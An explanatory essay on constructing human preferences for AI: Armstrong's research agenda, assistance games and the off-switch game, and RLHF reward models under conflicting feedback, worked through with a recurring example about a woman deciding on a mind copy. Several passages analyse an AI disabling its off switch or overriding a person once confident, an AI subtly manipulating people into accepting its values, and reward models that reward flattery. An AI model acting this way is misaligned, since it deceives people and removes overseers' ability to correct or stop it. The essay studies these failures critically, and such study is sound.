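Claude can ask Ana about her friends without knowing what she would want on reflection, but an AI that maximises a utility function needs a number for every outcome. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, published a research agenda for producing those numbers. He describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. If he is right, nobody has a complete utility function for an AI to discover, so somebody has to construct one.

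In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong calls underdefinedness the hardest of these problems. People's preferences rely on concepts that combine things that usually occur together, and a new situation can separate those things. He imagines someone breeding a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Slavery normally involves coercion, and people normally enjoy what they want at least a little. Neither is true here, so ordinary views about slavery don't settle what to think of this case.

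### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong's agenda starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within her own mental model between situations that differ in only one respect. For example, she might prefer seeing a film with a friend to seeing it alone. Her model contains only the film, herself and the friend.

Armstrong first defined a partial preference as a function J on pairs of imagined situations. If J(s, s′) is positive, the person prefers s to s′, and the size of J(s, s′) is the weight, or how strongly she feels. Swapping the situations reverses the sign, and J is undefined for the many pairs she isn't thinking about. He revised the definition in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, then marked the revision obsolete.

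The earlier theorem doesn't rule this approach out, because it covers only behaviour, and mental models are evidence from inside the brain. Suppose Clara eats the doughnut while picturing herself ill afterwards and judging that outcome to be worse. An AI that could read this judgment would have reason to reject the explanation that she wants to be ill. It could also detect a lie, which Armstrong describes as a gap between what a person says and what they are modelling.

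But we need a normative assumption to count Clara's judgment as what she wants and her reaching for the doughnut as a mistake. Armstrong accepts this and says that no one is objectively required to define preferences his way. The assumption also needs refining for cases such as a fear of flying, which may be a subconscious partial preference that the person would rather not have.

Reading a mental model means working out what patterns of brain activity refer to. Armstrong would test this by prediction. If a pattern stands for rabbits, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. This test seems harder to apply to "better", since the only things outside the person's head to compare it with are what they say and do.

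### Brief questions

Asking someone a question can get her to form a mental model, but it can also create the preference, as it seems to have done with the poetry reading. Armstrong's compromise is the one-step hypothetical. This is a brief prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, that gets a person to imagine and judge a situation without a long description that could sway her. It must be the first such prompt within a short period, perhaps a week.

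Nobody could collect all these answers from a real person, because only one question can come first. The AI would have to estimate how she would answer each of millions of questions if it were the first, so it would rely mostly on counterfactual preferences. Armstrong calls this the first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition. The AI estimates what she would think about a new problem, without assuming she is any cleverer than she is now.

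This narrows down which situations count, excluding years of simulated life and an hour with a salesman. But the AI could shorten the doctor's question and the friend's story to one sentence each, and Ruth might still say yes to one and no to the other. Armstrong expects such contradictions and wants to use both answers. The resulting utility function then depends on how many questions of each kind are included, and there is no natural list of all the short questions someone could ask.

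One commenter on the agenda objected that people often have no mental model of a choice between tea and coffee until someone offers it, and that the model they then form depends on how the offer is worded. Armstrong replied that their tastes, and their views about how to make such choices, could still determine the answer. This reply is convincing for tea, but Ruth has no existing taste in mind copies that could determine her answer.

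Armstrong reduces the weight of answers about extreme situations, because the concepts in them may no longer mean what they usually do. If plants were conscious, for example, it's unclear whether they would still be plants in the ordinary sense. He also suggests slightly penalizing ambiguous extreme situations to discourage the AI from creating them. A future like *Star Trek* isn't extreme in this sense, since its characters face choices that a present-day audience understands.

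### From comparisons to a utility function

Once the AI has estimated the comparisons and their weights, the default procedure has three main steps:

1. Group similar comparisons and generalise each group to cover all possible outcomes. A reluctance to walk down a dark alley might become a preference against violence and theft anywhere.
2. Normalise the generalised preferences, which means putting them on a common scale.
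3. Multiply each preference by its weight and add up the results.

By default, Armstrong adds preferences about the world together. He considers preferences about one's own identity more fragile, so he combines them using a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score. This discourages the AI from completely sacrificing one identity preference for the others.

Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. By default, wanting to be thin gets no priority over wanting a slice of cake. But many people think their long-term preferences should count for more, and the AI would adjust the weights to match. Armstrong originally left rationality to the meta-preferences too, as one way people resolve contradictions, but in *Toy model #6* he considers making it an explicit part of the process.

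The procedure corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a person only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI keeps his preferences for happiness and respect and steers him away from the date. But it doesn't correct vices, so a cruel person's utility function will reflect his cruelty.

Armstrong works through the procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. For a red cube, the robot prefers the right bin to the wrong bin with a weight of 20, the right bin to the floor with a weight of 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with a weight of 12. These weights are inconsistent, because the last two add up to a difference of 24 between the right and wrong bins, not 20. The procedure assigns compromise utilities of about 10.5 to the right bin, 0 to the floor and about -10.5 to the wrong bin.

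The robot's preferences are also incomplete. It dislikes objects moving further along a conveyor belt, but it has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one on the floor. The procedure therefore assigns the belt and the floor the same average utility. As a result, an egg at the start of the belt scores higher than an egg on the floor, which Armstrong admits is odd.

A meta-preference that only the bins should matter removes this oddity. Its weight of only 2 is enough because it acts on the weights of the robot's belt preferences, which are 2 and 1. Armstrong gave the robot this meta-preference, but a person with a similar gap might not have one that helps.

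### Two ways to scale Ruth's preferences

Armstrong says he found no intrinsically good way to normalise preferences, though several seem acceptable to him. He was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome 0. Another reasonable method, min-max normalisation, gives the best outcome 1 and the worst 0.

Suppose Ruth could have no copy, a stored copy or a running copy, and has three partial preferences that bear on the decision:

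- **Work (weight 5).** She would rather finish her life's work than leave it unfinished. Only a running copy could help her finish it.
- **Rival (weight 3).** She would rather be the only person living her life than share it. Having no copy and having a stored copy both satisfy this.
- **Savings (weight 1).** She would rather leave her savings to her niece than spend them. Either kind of copy would use them up, so only having no copy satisfies this.

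The clinic has stopped offering storage, so the AI has to choose between no copy and a running copy. These are the weighted scores:

| | Min-max: no copy | Min-max: running copy | Mean-max: no copy | Mean-max: running copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 5 | -2.5 | 5 |
| Rival | 3 | 0 | 3 | -6 |
| Savings | 1 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 |
| **Total** | **4** | **5** | **1.5** | **-1.5** |

An AI that uses min-max makes the copy but one that uses mean-max doesn't, because of the rival preference. Two of the three options satisfy that preference, so if satisfying it counts as 1 and violating it as 0, the average is 2/3. The best options are 1/3 above the average and the running copy is 2/3 below it. Mean-max stretches the scale so that the best options score 1 and the running copy scores -2. Multiplying by the weight of 3 gives the running copy -6.

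The mean-max result also depends on including storage, which Ruth can't have, in the average. If the AI leaves it out, every preference scores either 1 or -1, and the running copy wins by 1 to -1. So somebody has to decide which outcomes go into the average. In Armstrong's full procedure, the generalised preferences cover all possible universes.

Reducing the weights of unfamiliar preferences can also backfire. Suppose the AI halves the weight of the rival preference to 1.5 because nobody has ever shared her life with a copy, but keeps the full weight of preferences about finishing work and leaving savings because people have always had those. With storage back in the average, mean-max gives the running copy 1.5 and no copy 0. The reduction weakens Ruth's objection to the unfamiliar option but not her reason for wanting it. Armstrong's penalty for ambiguous situations would put the running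 copy below no copy only if it were larger than 1.5, and he describes it as slight.

### How much the choice of method matters

Armstrong expects choices like these to change the outcome a lot without making it much worse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines someone torn between maximising total and average welfare. A powerful AI might create very different worlds depending on whether it weighted them 50–50 or 45–55. But the person isn't sure of the exact split, so if one world isn't a disaster for her, the other shouldn't be either. If a small change in the method did cause a disaster, Armstrong would conclude that something was wrong with the whole approach.

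This is a good argument about outcomes that a person strongly opposes. If Ruth also had a preference against being tortured, with a weight of 100, it would outweigh everything in the table under either method. The argument is less reassuring about the running copy, which min-max ranks first of her three options and mean-max ranks last. It may also be impossible to undo the decision without killing someone. Armstrong judges the quality of an outcome informally, by people's current preferences. But the two methods rank Ruth's options differently based on the same current preferences, so we can't use this standard to determine whether the wrong choice would be a minor loss or a serious wrong.

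### Objections and replies

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the first step, generalising partial preferences, which Armstrong had suggested standard machine learning could already do. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. This is a philosophical problem, and grouping similar answers won't solve it. Dai suggested that researchers might first have to understand how people do philosophy, and then teach it to an AI.

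Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do the task, but he assigned the problem to an earlier part of the agenda, which connects the symbols in a person's head to the world. Moving the problem there doesn't make it easier. Ruth thinks keeping a copy on a shelf might be cruel, but that depends on whether a stored copy can feel anything, and she doesn't know.

Another commenter argued that once someone has specified a model of a person and a procedure for extracting her values, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he talks about constructing a utility function rather than learning one. Developers can still reject a utility function if it leads to outcomes they would recognise as terrible, such as an AI ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain, but they can't use this check to choose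 between the two versions for Ruth.

People might also reject whatever the AI produces simply because an AI produced it. Armstrong calls this one of his two biggest conceptual worries. In the agenda, he suggests involving people in the process, but also says that if the result seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A commenter pointed out that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Manipulation would also undermine the purpose of asking brief questions, which is to avoid changing people's preferences.

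*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, argues that too many parts of the proposal are designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with lots of computing power beat systems carefully designed around human reasoning. The critique adds that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous for an AI to follow, which is a problem for a method that relies on meta-preferences. Armstrong replied to the first point that image recognition has correct answers to test a system against. More data can't show that a utility function is too simple if there is no ideal one to compare it with. He gave the agenda about a 10% chance of working by itself and a 95% chance of contributing useful ideas to other methods.

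#### Why it has to be a utility function

Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability. Someone with cyclic preferences can escape a money pump by noticing the cycle and refusing to trade further, but what she ends up with then depends on the order of the offers. He expects people who can modify their own minds to become more consistent under this sort of pressure, and he would rather choose the utility function deliberately than leave it to chance.

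He also says that a utility function can represent almost any behaviour. It can represent a strict rule, for example, by assigning 1 to obeying it and 0 to breaking it. This weakens the argument from stability, because a utility function that rewards "whatever she wants at the time" doesn't stop her preferences from drifting. Fixing them at one moment would stop the drift, but Armstrong admits that his proposal doesn't fully capture people's wish to keep improving morally.

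One commenter agreed that preferences had to be combined in some formal way but doubted that a utility function was the right one. For example, developers may care about how a robot makes decisions, such as whether it accepts correction. To express this as a utility function, they have to translate it into scores for states of the world, and each translation can introduce errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that alignment shouldn't treat preferences as basic.

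### Extending a concept to new situations

Armstrong's later work concentrates on generalisation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, he describes "model splintering", which happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together in a new situation. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to that situation. In the example discussed under the sympathetic critique, a woman who wants to stay healthy and a woman who wants to keep her body as it is may make the same choices at present. If doctors could replace every organ with a better machine, the first might agree and the second would refuse.

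Some extensions to new cases are easy, since a car painted a new colour is still a car. Others could be made in several ways, and Armstrong doesn't think human values have a true essence that would determine which is right. He is somewhat hopeful because people extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote it did not intend this.

By the time of the interview, the tests had covered only simple images. In one, an AI learned from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It was then shown pictures where the face and the word didn't match, and had to propose more than one possibility for what it had been rewarded for. Armstrong's company had published this test as a benchmark.

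In another example, the training images showed either two handwritten zeros, one above the other, or two handwritten ones arranged the same way. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an AI could also use the upper left curve of a zero, or hundreds of other details. Armstrong found that unlabelled images helped to narrow down the possible features. From many images of a zero above a one, the AI can learn that the top and bottom digits are separate features. He said that standard training methods were enough for this, though his team had yet to publish its method.

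The team had also considered CoinRun, a video game in which AI agents trained to reach a coin at the far right learn to run right, and ignore the coin if someone moves it. They began with images because these were easier. Armstrong said that success with images wouldn't justify using the same method on a powerful AI. He hoped the experiments would help him develop a theory.

After these tests find candidates, an AI has to choose between them. For now a human can say whether the face or the word matters, but Armstrong regards this as a stopgap. One of his suggestions is to combine the candidates conservatively, so that the AI looks for outcomes that do reasonably well on all of them. For example, someone may have no settled view on how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost any answer she might give would lead the AI to avoid both a world without art and a world without people.

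When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed him, Armstrong acknowledged that conservative combination doesn't work when the candidates are direct opposites. Filan's example was a man who wants a high bank balance now, but might want a low one as soon as some irrelevant number passes a threshold. Armstrong would reasonably ignore that possibility because nothing the man has said or done supports it.

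Ruth's case is harder because both candidates have support. She believes that she shouldn't use other people for her own projects. Making a copy to finish her work would violate that belief if the exploitation argument is right, but not if the continuation argument is right, because the copy would then be her. Armstrong says that most of the problem is solved once the right extension is among the candidates, but here both candidates are obvious from the start and the AI still has to choose.

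## Assistance games: acting while uncertain what a person wants

Armstrong's procedure needs the right extension of Ruth's beliefs before it can give the copy a number. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would have the AI keep both extensions open and let Ruth correct it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give his proposal as three principles:

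1. The AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The AI is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle is the unusual one. An AI that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If it is instead unsure what Ruth wants, it can treat her reaching for the off switch as a sign that it has misunderstood her.

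### A reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot, a type of model now called an assistance game. At each step both of them act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, aH, aR; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aH and aR are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes everything the human wants. The human learns θ at the start and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior probability of each possible θ. They share a reward, so if the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot's objective is for her to have coffee, not to drink coffee itself.

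The robot's belief is a probability for each possible θ, which it revises whenever the person acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act as well as possible using only the current state and its current belief.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot starts with no idea how much she favours either and assumes she is acting as if alone, it will conclude from the two paperclips that she probably likes paperclips a good deal more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore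 does better overall by choosing a slightly worse option herself to show the robot that she values the two about equally. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning excludes such teaching because it assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the model to a single decision. Suppose Ruth's AI is considering selling her house while prices are high. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the sale is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth -10. It can sell without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give her the chance to switch it off:

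- **Selling without asking** is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring to Ruth** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always allows a good sale and stops a bad one.

Deferring is better by 4, the average loss that Ruth prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

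Now suppose Ruth makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good sale goes ahead with probability 1 - e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 - 10e.

This beats selling without asking only when e is below 0.4. If she decides by flipping a coin, deferring is worth 1, and the AI does better by disabling the switch.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the AI thinks the sale is good with probability p, which is at least a half, then selling is worth 20p - 10 and deferring is worth 10p - 10e. Deferring is better when e is less than 1 - p, which means Ruth is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. An AI that is 99% sure will override anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. Overriding is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool,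 which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But this rule makes the AI's obedience depend on its confidence being justified.

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the human is noisily rational, so she errs less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of errors and any beliefs and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

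Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as unsure as possible, because an AI that never knows what Ruth wants is little use to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the AI's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether Ruth would have pressed it.

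### Stated rewards and unfamiliar places

People also tell machines what they want by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence about what the designer wanted, but only for the environments she had in mind when she wrote it. This inference assumes that designers tend to pick a reward function that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly.

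Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in summer. She sets a penalty of 1 for each step on pavement and 3 for each step on grass. She never thinks about ice, so its penalty is 0. In winter the robot can take ten steps on pavement around a frozen pond or four steps across it. A robot that takes the penalties literally crosses the ice. One that uses inverse reward design doesn't treat the 0 as evidence of what she wants, because any penalty for ice would have produced the same behaviour in summer.

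Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the pond, though. Suppose it considers penalties of 0, 1 and 5 per step on ice equally likely. The average is 2, which gives crossing an expected penalty of 8, and the robot should still cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. A robot that plans for the worst of the three penalties assigns crossing a penalty of 20 and goes around.

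This is a sensible way to read old instructions. If Ruth wrote rules for her AI before anyone could copy a mind, the rules don't cover copying, even if a formula extends neatly to it. But the method treats this gap as not knowing how much she values a copy, which assumes that she values it by some amount.

### Learning a value that isn't there

All of these models contain one true reward. In the original assistance game, θ never changes and the human knows it from the start. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes the human's behaviour at least approximately follows a utility function, and inverse reward design assumes the designer implicitly knows the true reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being uncertain which utility function someone has is different from being uncertain whether she has one. If some of her values can't be compared, the function the AI is trying to estimate doesn't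 exist.

The difference matters because a Bayesian AI starts with a probability for each hypothesis, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what the AI observed. These probabilities always add up to 1. If "she has no settled preference" isn't among the hypotheses, no answer she gives can make it more likely.

Suppose Ruth agrees to the copy 70% of the time when the AI asks in the doctor's words, and 30% of the time when it asks in the friend's words. Suppose also that she forgets each conversation, so the AI can ask again without the first answer affecting the second. It considers only two hypotheses, that she wants the copy and that she doesn't, and begins with 50% on each. It assumes that her answers match what she wants 70% of the time. Each yes then multiplies the odds that she wants the copy by 7/3, and each no divides them by 7/3. After 20 questions,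 the typical results are:

| How the AI asks | Ruth's answers | Probability that she wants the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the doctor's words | 14 yes, 6 no | 99.9% |
| Always in the friend's words | 6 yes, 14 no | 0.1% |
| Ten times each way | 10 yes, 10 no | 50% |

In the first two rows the AI is almost certain, and further questions make it more certain. It can't tell from the data that something is wrong, because 70% of her answers agreed, as it expected.

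The AI also stops deferring to Ruth. By the rule from the off-switch game, an AI this confident should override her unless she errs less than about once in 900 decisions, and it believes she errs 30% of the time. It began uncertain and ready to learn, as Russell recommends, but after 20 questions it has a reason to disable its off switch. Its assumptions imply that both wordings are equally informative, so it had no reason to try the other one.

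Mixing the wordings avoids that mistake but can lead to another. Suppose the AI allows the copy's value to be any number and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict how often Ruth will say yes. Equal numbers of yes and no then point to a value of 0, and after 400 answers the margin of error is about 0.2 either way. Because the AI has treated her shifting answers as noise around a fixed value, it is confident that she is indifferent, even though she isn't indifferent after either conversation. It would sign her up for any small benefit worth more than 0.2.

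*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an example closer to real indifference, in which a person wants an upright structure and doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces.

#### What the fixed reward is good for

Assuming a fixed reward removes the AI's incentive to manipulate people. If θ is already fixed, the AI gains nothing by persuading Ruth to say yes, because its reward depends on what she wants rather than what she says. RLHF lacks this protection, so it can reward flattery.

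The protection disappears if her saying yes is what makes the copy valuable to her. Suppose a yes makes the copy worth 10 to her, and after a no the AI leaves things as they are, which is worth 0. Asking in the doctor's words is then worth 7 on average and asking in the friend's words 3, so the AI should send the doctor. This is the same problem as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preference θ differ in every round, but the whole sequence of preferences must be settled before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. In this setting, the paper gives efficient methods by which a human and an assistant can learn, over many rounds, to earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves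 that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. When preferences can respond to earlier rounds, it proves fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn.

Ruth is closer to the second case, because how the AI asks affects what she goes on to want. But those limits concern an adversary who picks each preference to make the assistant fail. Ruth isn't doing that, so the limits don't show that helping her is hopeless.

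### When the AI's model of a person is wrong

Two papers from 2017 examined what happens when the AI's assumptions about a person are wrong in more ordinary ways. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants and acts on that. Following every order is best only if the human never makes a mistake. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot's model of her is right, that robot does better in the long run, but it must sometimes disobey her to do so.

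They then gave simulated robots the wrong list of things the human might care about. Robots with irrelevant extra items on their list were too obedient, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with items missing were not obedient enough, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

Suppose a cleaning robot considers cleanliness and speed but not noise. Its owner tells it to use a broom at night. The broom is slower than the vacuum cleaner and leaves more dirt, so the order seems bad however the robot weighs cleanliness against speed. The robot therefore attributes the order to human error and starts vacuuming.

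Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys unconditionally at first, perhaps for ten orders, and checks whether it could have made sense of each one. If too many look like mistakes under every weighting, it probably has items missing and should keep obeying. This worked in their simulations. But the test looks at each order by itself, so it wouldn't detect orders that are each reasonable but contradict one another, such as Ruth's cycle of no copy, a stored copy and a running copy.

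In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the off-switch result fails when people most need it. In Carey's example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

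An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because even the worse of its two values beats the safe action. Half the time it loses 50. These losses occur in 5% of all cases and lower the average by 2.5, which is more than the human can make up in the other 95%. An off switch doesn't help, because the AI assigns 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to carrying on. Learning more about the human doesn't help either, since the error is in how the AI uses what it learns.

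Forcing the AI to obey the switch helps. The human orders the safe action and presses the switch if the AI starts the risky one. This earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But the AI will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can, and then the average is negative again. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain AI are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

The 10% is invented, and no design survives every possible bug. But I think Carey is right that people want a switch to work when the rest of the system has gone wrong, and the theorems assume that the rest of the system is right. Leaving out the possibility that Ruth has no settled preference is also an error in the AI's model, and it is much harder to spot than a wrong sign because it is part of the game's definition. Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra items doesn't fix this error. Extra items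 are harmless because the true θ is still on the longer list, but here there may be no true θ.

### Giving the AI a better model of the human

Several researchers have replied to such criticisms by making the simulated human more realistic. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve assistance games that doesn't require the human to be rational, so designers could use it with models of biased planners. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a human who makes mistakes because her abilities are limited. They show that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility function, rather than producing only a single best estimate.

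A designer could also tell the AI about framing. Let v be the copy's real value to Ruth, d the push she gets from the doctor's words, and f the push from the friend's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, saying yes 70% and 30% of the time means that

v + d = 0.85 and v + f = -0.85.

The two equations have three unknowns. She wants the copy if the doctor's wording is neutral (d = 0), but not if the friend's wording is neutral (f = 0). With more answers, the AI can estimate the two sums more precisely, but it can never separate v from the pushes. Its conclusion about what she wants therefore depends on a normative assumption about which wording is neutral.

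The designer could decline to make it and leave the AI unsure. This is better than false confidence, but it weakens the argument for deferring. The AI already knows that Ruth will say yes to the doctor's wording 70% of the time whether v is positive or negative, so it learns nothing about v from her answer. If the AI is 60% sure that a copy would be good for her, with the same stakes as the house sale, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Ruth's decision is now like a random event that sometimes switches the AI off, and *The Off-Switch Game* showed that an AI has no reason to want such an event.

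In an assistance game, the AI should defer to Ruth because her decision is evidence about a value that already exists. It is also her life, which is a good reason to let her decide anyway, but that reason doesn't come from assistance games.

Benavoli and colleagues come closest to dealing with a missing preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the AI, since she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. They propose dropping completeness, the assumption that she can compare any two options, and letting her report when she can't. The AI would then have a hypothesis that fits someone with incomplete preferences. That hypothesis fits Ruth less well after she has talked to the doctor or the friend, because she then has a firm answer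 and would report it.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a problem with more than 10^400. A human builds a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks in a version of Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Both gain 1 point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

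A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed while still guessing what the human wanted were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts what the human will do next, and the assistant uses both predictions to search for a good plan.

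Laidlaw and colleagues first tested it with a simulated human, against assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

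Then 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

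The model of the human made a large difference. Assistants did worst when they had trained with simulated builders who were close to optimal, and best when they had trained with ones that combined planning with imitation of real players. This supports the people who want more realistic models, at least for how humans act. (The data on real players came from only five people.)

However, the experiment didn't test inconsistent preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a house to build and showed it as a transparent blueprint in the game, so there was a right answer for every block. Players could be slow or clumsy, but the way the assistant built the walls couldn't change which roof they were supposed to build. The study shows that an assistant can work out one goal from an enormous number of possible ones, which many people had doubted. It doesn't show what the assistant would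 do if there were no such goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a written description of a task, the assistant would try to help without seeing the description, and another model would judge whether it succeeded. This would reward the assistant for asking questions when a request is unclear, which RLHF often doesn't do. But every simulated user would have a description to consult, so the assistant would get no practice with people like Ruth, whose answer depends on the question.

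## Reward models that represent conflicting judgments

RLHF has no blueprint like the ones in the Minecraft study. Its training data combine the judgments of many annotators, who disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. An ordinary reward model turns these judgments into one score per response.

Suppose annotators compare three responses and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. If they judge each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three responses the same reward, as it did with Ruth's cycle over mind copies. This is because each response wins half of its comparisons, and the fitted rewards depend only on those totals.

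Nobody has to be incoherent for this to happen. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that works with these three rankings, from best to worst:

- **Ana:** C, A, B
- **Joe:** B, C, A
- **Clara:** A, B, C

Suppose that, of three annotators, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this cycle in majority preferences Condorcet's paradox. A single annotator could produce the same totals by judging each pair three times and making each of these choices twice. If the dataset doesn't record who made each judgment, a developer can't tell the two cases apart.

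### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for this missing information, which includes anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day, or the criterion she is using. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Wu corrupted, some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of labels has no input indicating which criterion produced which label.

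They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of A = average probability that A beats a response picked at random

In the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often has the higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. If some pairs are more common, the ranking can change. Suppose developers collect 200 comparisons of A with B and 200 of A with C, but only 100 of B with C. In the two-thirds cycle, C now wins 56% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 44%. C gets the highest reward only because A, which it usually beats, appears most often. Munos and colleagues prove that the learned rewards depend on how often each pair is sampled whenever the formula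 can't fit people's preferences exactly.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, and that could tell them about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 60% of the students are well off. A reply without grant information (A) is worth 1 to them and a reply with it (B) is worth 0. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher. But the average utilities are

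A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

B is far better on average if the two groups' utilities are on a common scale, which somebody has to choose. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that going by average utility risks favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences.

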